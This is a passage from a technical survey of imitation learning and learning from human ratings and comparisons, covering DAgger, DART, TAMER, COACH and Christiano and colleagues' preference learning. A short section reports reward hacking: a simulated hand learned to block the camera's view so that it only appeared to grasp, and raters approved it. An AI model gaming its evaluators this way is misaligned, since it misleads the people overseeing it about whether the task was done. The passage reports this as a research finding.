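*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced dataset aggregation, or DAgger, an algorithm that gets the same kind of guarantee with a single policy.

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, act with the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\hat\pi_i$. At each step the robot carries out the teacher's choice with probability $\beta_i$ and its own choice otherwise. Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, which makes the first round an ordinary demonstration. In the simplest version $\beta_i$ is 0 from then on.
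3. Run this mixture for $T$ steps, as many times as needed.
4. Have the teacher label every situation $s$ that came up with the action she would have taken, $\pi^*(s)$. The robot records these labels but does not act on them.
5. Add the labelled situations to $D$, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $D$ by ordinary supervised learning. Go back to line 2.
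7. After $N$ rounds, keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

If the first clone drifts towards the edge of the road, the teacher labels the view from there "steer back", and the next clone trains on that example. Pomerleau had to calculate such examples from the geometry of the camera, whereas DAgger gets them from the teacher, for the mistakes this particular learner makes.

One might worry that the method is always one step behind, since each policy trains on situations that its predecessors reached. The proof deals with this by borrowing from *online learning*, the study of repeated decisions in which the learner finds out its loss only after committing to a choice. Here the choice is a policy, and the loss $\ell_i$ is the error rate in the situations that round $i$ produces. Retraining on all data so far means choosing the policy that would have had the lowest total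 loss up to now. For suitable losses this strategy has *no regret*: over $N$ rounds, its average loss exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount $\gamma_N$ that shrinks to zero,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\hat\pi_i) \;\le\; \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N .$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of that best single policy on all the collected data. With $\beta_i = 0$, the left-hand side is the average of the policies' errors, each measured in the situations that policy encounters. At least one policy does no worse than this average, so the recoverability theorem limits its extra cost to about $uT\varepsilon_N$. Intuitively, as Duisterhof and colleagues explain, each new batch is a smaller share of the total data, so the policy stabilizes and then meets situations like those it trained on.

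The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to $uT$. The guarantee also requires a simple bowl-shaped loss, as in linear regression, and deep neural networks do not have one. Bagnell reports that DAgger still works well for many learners that the theory does not cover. A more serious limit is that the bound is weak when $\varepsilon_N$ is large, which happens if no single policy can both drive normally and recover from every early mistake in the data.

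### Karts, Mario and a forest

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person steered, and a simple linear controller learned to copy the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and none showed a recovery. Bagnell puts its failures at three or four per lap. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, whereas with DAgger it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15.

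In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the learner saw only features of the image. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A clone trained only on the planner's play sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle and stayed there, because its data included no examples of that position. The learner trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner labelled those positions with the action to take, so it learned to get free. It travelled 2,980 units per stage on average, out of roughly 4,250. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the teacher acted half the time in round 2, a quarter in round 3 and so on, possibly because less of the early data then showed Mario stuck in one place.

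DAgger helped less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. A program that used the previous letter, and was always given the correct one during training, got 83.6%. Training with DAgger raised this to 85.5%. Only a small part of the input depends on the program's own earlier guesses, so errors compound less.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a 420-gram drone with one cheap camera that flew forward at constant speed among trees and had to learn from a human pilot when to swerve left or right. Pilots avoid trees early, so the demonstrations contained no hard turns close to a trunk. The team ran three rounds of DAgger in each of two places, with a better camera in the second.

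| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Trees | About one per 12 × 12 m | About one per 3 × 3 m |
| Speed | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Drone's average distance per failure | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| The same, ignoring branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot | Over 220 m without hitting a tree | About 80 m per failure |

The drone flew 3.4 km in total and avoided more than 680 trees. Many of its failures happened because the controller had no memory, not because errors compounded. The drone would dodge one tree, see another, turn back and hit the first one sideways, because that tree had left the camera's view. The outdoor flights are weaker evidence for DAgger than the kart races, because each round added data as well as changing where the data came from, and the team did not fly a clone trained on the same amount of ordinary demonstration.

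### Agreeing with the teacher is not the same as doing well

DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates the problem with a car learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert's advice is easy to predict because it is always "straight ahead". A policy that drives off immediately therefore disagrees with the expert only briefly, and by DAgger's measure it may beat a policy that stays on the road but makes small steering errors throughout.

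Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) formalized a similar worry as a theorem in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. A simple example has three forks in a row and a learner that can only go left every time or right every time. The teacher goes left at every fork, but if the learner goes right at the first one, the best it can do is keep going right. A learner that starts out going right therefore receives the labels "left, right, right" on every run. Because two of the three labels are "right", retraining never changes its policy, even with unlimited data. Ordinary demonstrations would have taught it to go left. A learner is unlikely to start out going right if it has many initial demonstrations, and one that could choose differently at different forks would avoid the problem. The result does not contradict DAgger's guarantee, because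 here $\varepsilon_N$ is large.

Ross and Bagnell's remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), measures how serious mistakes are. The learner acts until a random moment, tries some action, and then the teacher takes over and finishes the task. The total cost from that moment on becomes the training label. If the action sent the car over the cliff, the total cost is very high even with an excellent driver taking over, so the learner finds out that this mistake matters more than a slight wobble. However, each run produces only one label, while DAgger gets one for every step, and somebody has to be able to measure the cost.

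### People label poorly when they are not in control

DAgger assumes that the expert's action $\pi^*(s)$ is available for any situation. A human expert has to produce it while watching a robot that doesn't respond to their commands. The drone's pilot turned the joystick too far because he couldn't see what his commands would have done, and he reacted late when the drone did something unexpected. The team added a line on the screen that moved with the joystick, and let the pilot label recordings played back at a third of normal speed. They also let him take over before a crash, so the data left out the most dangerous situations.

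Laskey and colleagues measured the problem by having ten students teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more in the same way and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts on half-speed video. Robots that learned from demonstrations alone succeeded about 60% of the time, and those that learned from the labels about 40%. Five of the students also drove the arm and afterwards labelled the same movements. Their labels correlated with their driving at 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving in and out. Bad labels probably explain only part of the gap, since the robot's own attempts also took it into awkward positions that needed more complicated corrections.

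One answer is to let the person decide when to take over. In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), where HG stands for "human-gated", the learner drives until the person judges that it is in trouble. She then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and returns control. Training uses only her actions while she is in control, so she always feels the effect of what she does. With DAgger's random mixing, control can switch between the person and the learner at any step, which feels to a driver like a lag in the steering.

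Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a road with parked cars to weave around. In simulation, DAgger's policies became erratic in later rounds, as the person's share of control fell, while HG-DAgger's kept improving. They also tested a real car, with simulated obstacles for safety, on just five layouts. The clone left the road six times and hit one obstacle, DAgger's policy left the road once and hit one obstacle, and HG-DAgger's did neither. They treat the result as a reason for further tests. HG-DAgger also needs someone who can spot danger and react quickly.

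The moments when people took over helped identify dangerous situations. Kelly and colleagues' learner was a group of networks whose outputs differed more in less familiar situations. They set a threshold at the typical level of difference when people took over. When they started the simulated car in situations above that threshold, it crashed 12 times as often as in similar situations below it. A robot can use such a signal to ask for help, but it has to ask at the right time. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) identifies the timing of takeovers as a key factor in how useful the corrections are.

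*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) instead uses software to add small random errors to the teacher's commands while she demonstrates the task. She corrects the errors as they happen, and her corrections provide the examples of recovery that ordinary demonstrations lack. Pomerleau had rejected having the driver swerve deliberately because the network would learn the swerve along with the recovery. DART avoids this problem by recording the teacher's own commands without the added errors.

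The noise should resemble the mistakes the robot will actually make. DART therefore trains a first policy $\hat\pi$ on a few demonstrations, and measures how its actions differ from the teacher's:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\!\top} .$$

This matrix gives the size and direction of the typical error. The software draws noise from a bell curve with the same shape, usually scaled up because the robot will make larger errors on its own than on the teacher's path.

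Four people used DART to teach a robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other items in a cupboard. Each gave 40 demonstrations, and the robot then cleared a path to the bottle 79% of the time, compared with 49% for ordinary cloning. Doubling the noise lowered success to 72%, perhaps because it made the teachers' job too hard. In simulated walking tasks, where the teacher was a program, DART matched DAgger with far less danger during training. On the most complex body, the noise reduced the teacher's reward by 5%, whereas DAgger's early policies received over 80% less reward than the teacher.

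### When cloning is good enough

The quadratic bound became standard teaching. In spring 2026, a University of Washington course still taught that cloning needs "a quadratic amount of data" and may do badly even then. But cloned policies have learned long tasks from ordinary demonstrations. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to check the coverage of the data, the training choices and the conditions of use before blaming a failure on supervised learning itself. Theorists have spent several years working out when pessimism about cloning is justified, and they have reached different answers because they start from different assumptions.

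Rajaraman and colleagues' *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) supports the pessimists. It expresses performance in terms of the number of demonstrations $N$ instead of a given error rate. With $|S|$ possible situations and a horizon of $T$ steps, the learner can fall short of the expert by as much as about $|S|T^2/N$ whatever method it uses, so doubling the horizon can require four times as many demonstrations. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that this remains true even if the learner can question the expert as it goes. The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the hardest tasks are like the mountain ridge, where one mistake is final and no later advice helps. The second is that the right action in a situation may be different at every step, so what the learner finds out at step 5 doesn't help it at step 6. If the learner knows exactly how its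 actions change the world, $T^2$ falls to $T^{3/2}$, which for 100 steps is a tenfold reduction. A follow-up, *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), established that this rate is optimal, assuming an expert who always acts the same way in a given situation at a given step.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, by Spencer, Bagnell and colleagues, argues against the causal explanation of the brake-light problem. It also divides tasks into three regimes, based on what the learner can represent and what the teacher's data cover.

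| Regime | Can the learner represent the teacher's policy? | Do the demonstrations cover the situations the clone reaches? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not needed | Cloning, with enough demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | No | Yes, if only rarely | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | A teacher who labels the learner's own situations |

"Feedback in Imitation Learning" found that the usual imitation learning benchmarks were in the easy regime, where plain cloning did excellently. Success on them is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on harder tasks. The Mario game looks like a hard case, because the planner that demonstrated it used information the learner couldn't see and never stood against an obstacle.

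Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed how favourable the easy regime can be. The quadratic bound keeps $\varepsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows, but a longer demonstration also contains more examples, so $\varepsilon$ should fall. A simplified version of the argument, for a teacher who always does the same thing in the same situation, goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's policy is one of $M$ candidates. Consider a candidate that departs from the teacher at some point in more than a fraction $\delta$ of her runs. The chance that it agrees with $n$ complete demonstrations is at most $(1-\delta)^n$. After

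$$n = \frac{\ln (M/p)}{\delta}$$

demonstrations, every such candidate has been caught out, except with probability $p$. For a million candidates, $\delta = 1\%$ and $p = 5\%$, that takes about 1,700 demonstrations, whether each has 100 steps or 10,000. A surviving clone behaves exactly like the teacher in at least 99% of runs. If $R$ is the most that a bad run can cost, its expected extra cost is at most $\delta R$.

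The horizon now matters only through $R$ and $M$. If the task either succeeds or fails, $R$ is 1 and the horizon no longer matters. If every step can cost something, $R$ equals $T$ and the growth is linear, which people had thought only interactive methods such as DAgger could achieve. Rajaraman and colleagues' quadratic growth returns when the policy can differ at every step, because $\ln M$ then grows with $T$ as well. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, interaction cannot improve on cloning in the worst case. Their proof covers training that maximises the log-probability of the teacher's actions, as supervised fine-tuning does.

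All this depends on the learner being able to represent the teacher's policy exactly. The kart's linear controller could come close to a person's steering but could hardly match it exactly, which would explain why more laps did not help. In 2016, Laskey and colleagues had found the same dependence in 100 simulated grid worlds. DAgger clearly beat cloning when the learner was a simple linear classifier, but the advantage disappeared with deep decision trees that could represent the teacher's policy.

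The teacher's consistency matters too. If she acts partly at random, the gap between the learner's performance and hers can shrink as slowly as $T/\sqrt{n}$, according to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. The problem is worse when the teacher's actions are sometimes corrupted and the learner is supposed to copy what she intended. If each action is corrupted with probability $\eta$, the error bound in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) contains the factor $1/(1-\eta)^{T+2}$, which is nearly 190 for 100 steps and a 5% corruption rate. The paper proves that such exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case for any method that learns only from recordings.

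Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are usually continuous. A clone that chooses between left and right can match its teacher exactly, but one that sets a steering angle is always slightly off. The $\varepsilon$ of the quadratic bound, which counts any difference as a mistake, is then 1, and the bound is useless. The clone's performance depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. If a gripper starts a tenth of a millimetre off course and each step doubles the deviation, it is about 10 centimetres off after ten steps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that error can grow as $2^T$ for a clone that reacts only to the current state.

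Errors can compound this way in stable systems as well as in unstable ones, such as a balanced pole. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning When Actions Are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that even where disturbances die out quickly by themselves, and the teacher acts smoothly and predictably, there are tasks in which every smooth, predictable clone does exponentially worse in use than on the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show how to respond to a deviation the teacher never made, and the wrong response can enlarge it. The theorem has useful exceptions. Demonstrations can spread widely enough around the intended path to show the right responses, which is the purpose of DART's noise. The clone can also use a more complicated kind of policy, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, as many robot models now do.

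## From demonstrations to ratings and comparisons, 2006 to 2019

Cloning, DAgger and inverse reinforcement learning all need a teacher who can do the task or at least name the right action at each step. But people can often recognise good behaviour, such as a clean backflip, that they can't do themselves. From the mid-2000s, several research groups therefore asked people to judge what the learner did instead of showing it what to do. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, say this helps when a robot has more motors than a person can steer through a simple interface, and when only an expert can control the machine, as with a helicopter.

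### How people use a reward button

The obvious way to use a person's judgement in ordinary reinforcement learning is to give her a button and treat each press as the reward. This assumes that people use rewards to score what has just happened. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) tested this assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, where 18 people trained a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could use the mouse to send Sophie a reward between −1 and 1, and could attach the reward to an object by clicking on it. The researchers told participants that they could give Sophie feedback with these messages but could not tell her what to do.

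All but one of the participants taught Sophie the task, but many used the rewards to tell her what to do anyway. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf in front of her. No correct sequence of actions earns praise at that point, so they must have meant something like "pick this up next". The algorithm instead credited the reward to whatever Sophie had just done. Thomaz and Breazeal later got better results by giving people a separate way to guide her next action.

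People also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of rewards positive on average. Most participants did so even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong. Some said they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have stopped punishing her because she did not visibly react.

This bias can badly mislead a learner that tries to collect as much reward as possible. Say a trainer gives a robot +1 for putting a cup on a saucer and only −0.5 for lifting it off again. Each round trip earns half a point, so the best policy is to repeat it forever. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that earlier experiments often ran into such cycles.

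### TAMER: predicting the trainer's ratings

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), avoids the cycle by interpreting the ratings differently. An attentive trainer has already thought about where an action leads, so her rating covers its later consequences too. The learner doesn't need to add up future ratings. It learns a function $\hat H(s,a)$ that predicts the rating of action $a$ in state $s$, and then takes

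$$a = \arg\max_{a}\, \hat H(s,a).$$

When the cup is on the saucer, the predicted rating for lifting it is −0.5, so the robot leaves it there. The program learns $\hat H$ by ordinary supervised learning, moving its prediction towards each rating $h$ that the trainer gives. If she gives no rating, the program leaves its prediction unchanged, because she may have stopped paying attention.

Timing complicates this, since people need at least 0.2 seconds to react. In one of the two test tasks, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, so the action the trainer meant to rate was over by the time she pressed a key. TAMER divided each rating among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, according to how likely each was to be the one she was rating.

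In the other task, the puzzle game Tetris, human ratings produced a decent player quickly but did not improve it much further. Nine people each trained a player, and by the third game the players cleared 65.89 lines on average. At that stage, the programs in Knox and Stone's comparison that learned without a trainer cleared about five lines or none, but the best of them cleared more than 500,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the player any further. With the car, too, TAMER was ahead early on, but a well-tuned reinforcement learner had caught up after five attempts.

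### The same step, praised and punished

TAMER assumes that a given action in a given state deserves the same rating whenever it occurs. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. They told online participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and had it behave accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route, and participants rated its first step from −50 to 50.

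| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the green squares) | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright (took the same roundabout route) | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the shortest safe route) | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles a quantity that reinforcement learning researchers call the *advantage*,

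$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the total reward the learner can expect from state $s$ if it behaves as it usually does, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it takes action $a$ first. If three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 while the learner nearly always picks the worst, and about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. The advantage of the best action shrinks towards zero as the learner adopts it, and trainers likewise tend to stop praising actions they have come to expect.

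Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), applies each rating $f$ directly to the policy:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers and $\alpha$ for the size of the step. Praise makes the recent action more likely and punishment makes it less likely. If the ratings really equal the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum. For that, a trainer has to know how the learner currently behaves, which in practice she estimates by watching it.

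One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, the robot learned only three of the five and kept forgetting what it had learned earlier. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and later confirmed this with a single, weaker reward. TAMER treated the weak reward as the new correct value for staying, which was now lower than the value for driving forward, so the robot drove off. Under COACH, any praise strengthens the behaviour. The robot demonstration involved only one trainer, an expert who knew the algorithm, so the dog experiment is stronger evidence.

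### Asking which is better

If a person's standards shift as the learner improves, researchers can ask her which of two behaviours is better instead of asking her to score each one, because she will apply her current standard to both.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wrote *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. An engineer can say what a swarm should do together, but can hardly demonstrate it or work out a reward for a single robot. In their method, the robot shows one run, the expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert values. The estimate is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, but nobody has to design the features, because the program groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a run by the share of time the robot spends in each.

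On two simulated tasks, this method needed about 15 rankings to do as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. Each ranking was a yes-or-no answer, so giving 15 of them takes little effort compared with giving a demonstration. However, the "expert" was a formula that never made a mistake.

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short clips, because judging a whole run can be tedious. Both clips in a pair start from the same state, and the expert, which in this study was also a program, picks the one closer to the target behaviour. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what the target policy might be. To choose a question, it can draw two policies from this distribution and look for a starting state from which they behave very differently, so that the difference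 is easy to see and the answer helps the learner decide between them.

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, worked with real users and a two-armed Baxter robot at a grocery checkout. They compared the problem to web search, where users find it hard to name the best page for a query but easily click on a better one. The robot proposes a movement $y$, and the user either picks a better one from a ranked list or pushes the arm to correct a single point of the path. The improved movement $\bar y$ needn't be the best. The robot then shifts its weights towards the features of the improved version:

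$$w \leftarrow w + \phi(\bar y) - \phi(y).$$

If the robot carries a knife close to a flower and the user moves the path away, the robot gives more weight to keeping that distance. The features describe objects by properties such as "sharp" and "fragile" rather than by name, so the lesson also applies to scissors and a wine glass. Jain and colleagues proved that the robot's average shortfall, by the user's own standard, shrinks at the same rate as if she had demonstrated the best movement every time. Corrections that improve the movement only slightly slow the learning, but only by a constant factor. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016) extended the method to a second robot and to household chores, and reported that users could train the robots in a few minutes.

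Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues (2017) had the robot generate its own questions. Each was a pair of trajectories for a simulated car, chosen so that either answer would rule out many of the remaining reward functions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) later pointed out in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that questions that are efficient in theory can be impossible for a person to answer. For example, if a car is learning how fast its passenger wants to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 miles per hour, asking whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split the range in half, but she can't tell those speeds apart.

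Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract the person's own uncertainty. With $q$ for the answer and $\omega$ for the true reward weights, the value of a question is

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big],$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. For 24.9 against 25.1, the robot cannot predict the answer, so the first term is one bit. But the passenger would be guessing whatever her preference, so the second term is about one bit as well, and the question is worth nothing. Asking about 20 against 30 divides the range at the same place, and most people could answer.

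### Learning from 5,500 comparisons

These experiments used small problems or features that engineers had designed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the weighted features with a neural network and applied the idea to video games and simulated robots. The network $\hat r$ gives every step a reward based on the observation $o_t$ and the action $a_t$. For two clips $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

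$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)} .$$

This is the noisy-rationality model with two options, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. People should prefer a clip whose reward is one unit higher than the other's 73% of the time, and one whose reward is three units higher 95% of the time.

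Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\sum \big(\mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu_2 \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]\big)$$

over all pairs. If the person chose the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If she called it a tie, both are one half. People also press the wrong key now and then, even when one clip is far better. The formula alone would treat such a slip as nearly impossible and bend the reward to explain it, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The predicted probability then never leaves the range from 5% to 95%.

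Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more of the reward that $\hat r$ predicts.
2. The system cuts clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows them to a person in pairs. It prefers pairs on which three separately trained copies of the reward model disagree.
3. Supervised learning refits $\hat r$ to the answers so far, and the policy continues with the new version.

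The researchers took care to make the answers the only source of information about the goal. They blacked out the score on the game screens. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, since ending the episode would have revealed to the learner that falling is bad.

Most of the raters were contractors who had read a sentence or two about each task. They took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful to just as useful as perfect simulated ones. For a four-legged robot, human answers were more useful because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which was a helpful intermediate goal.

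The seven Atari games were harder. Human raters made 5,500 comparisons for each game. A second test used simulated raters that always preferred the clip with the higher game score.

| Game | Result, compared with learning from the real score |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 simulated answers |
| Seaquest | Close in the end with simulated answers, but slower |
| Q*bert | The same with simulated answers; with human ones it never got past the first level |
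| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal with simulated answers, though much better than at the start (20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough answers) |
| Enduro | Better with human answers |

In Enduro, a racing game, a learner that acts at random rarely overtakes a car, so it can learn almost nothing from the score. The human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, short clips may have been too confusing to judge. Across the games, human answers often worked about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers.

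The researchers then taught behaviours for which no score existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. In that time the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip. The researchers did the rating themselves for these new behaviours, so the times are a poor guide to how long a contractor would need.

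People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. The roughly 5,000 labels for a game took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. That made human judgement affordable as a training signal, arguably the paper's most important result. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the basic approach came from Akrour and colleagues.

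### Endless volleys and a hand that only seemed to grasp

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Choosing questions by disagreement, which the earlier work had emphasised, made less difference than one might expect, and in some tasks random questions worked better. With single frames instead of clips, a person would have had to make many more comparisons for the same result. In the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores.

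The most instructive change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning of training. The reward model then learned only from clips of unskilled play, and captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of strokes.

This is the distribution shift that DAgger was designed to fix, except that here it affects the reward model. A beginner at Pong rarely scores, so the early clips probably show little scoring. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that were not in the rated clips. The remedy is again on-policy data, so people are regularly asked about the learner's current behaviour. In the Atari runs, the reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers so that new ones would carry enough weight. Unlike plain cloning, reinforcement learning also searches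 for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so the policy is likely to find behaviour that the reward model overrates.

Another kind of failure occurred even with fresh comparisons. OpenAI trained a simulated hand to grasp an object, using ratings from people who watched it on video. The hand learned to move into the camera's line of sight in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on the video. The reward model had accurately learned what raters would approve of, but this was not quite what they wanted. More ratings of the same kind would have made the problem worse, because the raters approved of what they saw. OpenAI fixed this case by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth.

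### What a comparison leaves out

Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison carries at most one bit of information. A demonstration with 100 steps and three possible commands at each step can carry up to 158 bits, though most of them may have nothing to do with the goal. Someone who prefers one of two clips doesn't say which moment decided it or what the robot should have done instead. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), a researcher suggested letting people tell the algorithm more in less time by using language or pointing at the part of the screen they liked.

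The strength of a preference mostly disappears too. The pairwise formula uses only the difference between two totals, and the size of that difference shows up only in how often people choose the option with the lower total. If a rater always prefers a fast placing of the cup to a slow one, and a slow one to a spill, her answers fix the order of the three. But the robot can't learn from them whether saving two seconds is worth a 1% risk of spilling, because any reward function with the right order and large enough gaps fits her answers almost equally well.

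### Putting the two together

Demonstrations and comparisons have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. A demonstration shows roughly what the task looks like, which can let the learner skip the long early phase in which people compare clips of incompetent behavior. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Borja Ibarz and colleagues gave the learner recordings of human play from the beginning and had people compare clips of its own play as training went on. The demonstrations also served as extra comparisons. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that the method counts a human clip as better than any clip of the learner's. This assumption is reasonable while the learner is a beginner, but it becomes false once the learner plays better than the person did.

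Bıyık and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as evidence about the same weights $\omega$. The demonstrations set the robot's initial belief through the noisy-rationality model. Each answer to a comparison narrows this belief, and the robot stops asking when the next answer is worth less than the effort of giving it. They proved that demonstrations should come first, because the robot can then ask about whatever the demonstrations left uncertain. In user studies, a robot arm learned the reward more efficiently from the combination than from the alternatives, and people preferred the combination.

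Comparisons can also correct a demonstration that misrepresents what the teacher wants. Bıyık and colleagues cite a 2017 driving study which suggests that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. Cloning such a driver's behavior, even perfectly, would produce a car that is too aggressive for her, and so would inverse reinforcement learning.

Daniel Brown and colleagues used rankings to train policies that could outperform the teacher. Their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, 2019), starts with demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor. It fits a reward network to the ranking with the same pairwise formula that Christiano and colleagues used, then trains a policy on that reward. In video games and simulated robot tasks, the policy often did better than the best demonstration.

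For example, three demonstrations might leave a cup 8, 5 and 3 centimetres from the centre of the saucer. A clone would place it somewhere in that range. A method that assumes the teacher is nearly optimal might conclude that she prefers the cup about 5 centimetres off. If she ranks the closer placements higher, a robot that follows the trend will aim for the centre, which none of the demonstrations reached. This works only if the trend continues beyond the examples. If the demonstrations took 9, 7 and 5 seconds and she ranked the faster ones higher, the learned reward may favour placing the cup in one second, because the ranking contains no information about coffee spilling at that speed.

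## Compounding errors in language models

A language model trained on human text continues from its own words when it writes, so it can stray from its training data, as Pomerleau's van could. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a remedy that looks much like DAgger.

### Scheduled sampling

In ordinary training, which researchers call teacher forcing, the network always sees the true previous word. In scheduled sampling, at each word, the network sees the true previous word with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise sees its own prediction. The value of $\epsilon$ starts high and falls during training, much like the teacher's share of control in DAgger.

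On image captions, the method raised the score on a standard measure of overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. A network that saw only its own words from the start of training scored 11.2. The team's system won a captioning competition in 2015. The problem is clearest in a speech task, in which the network labelled short slices of sound.

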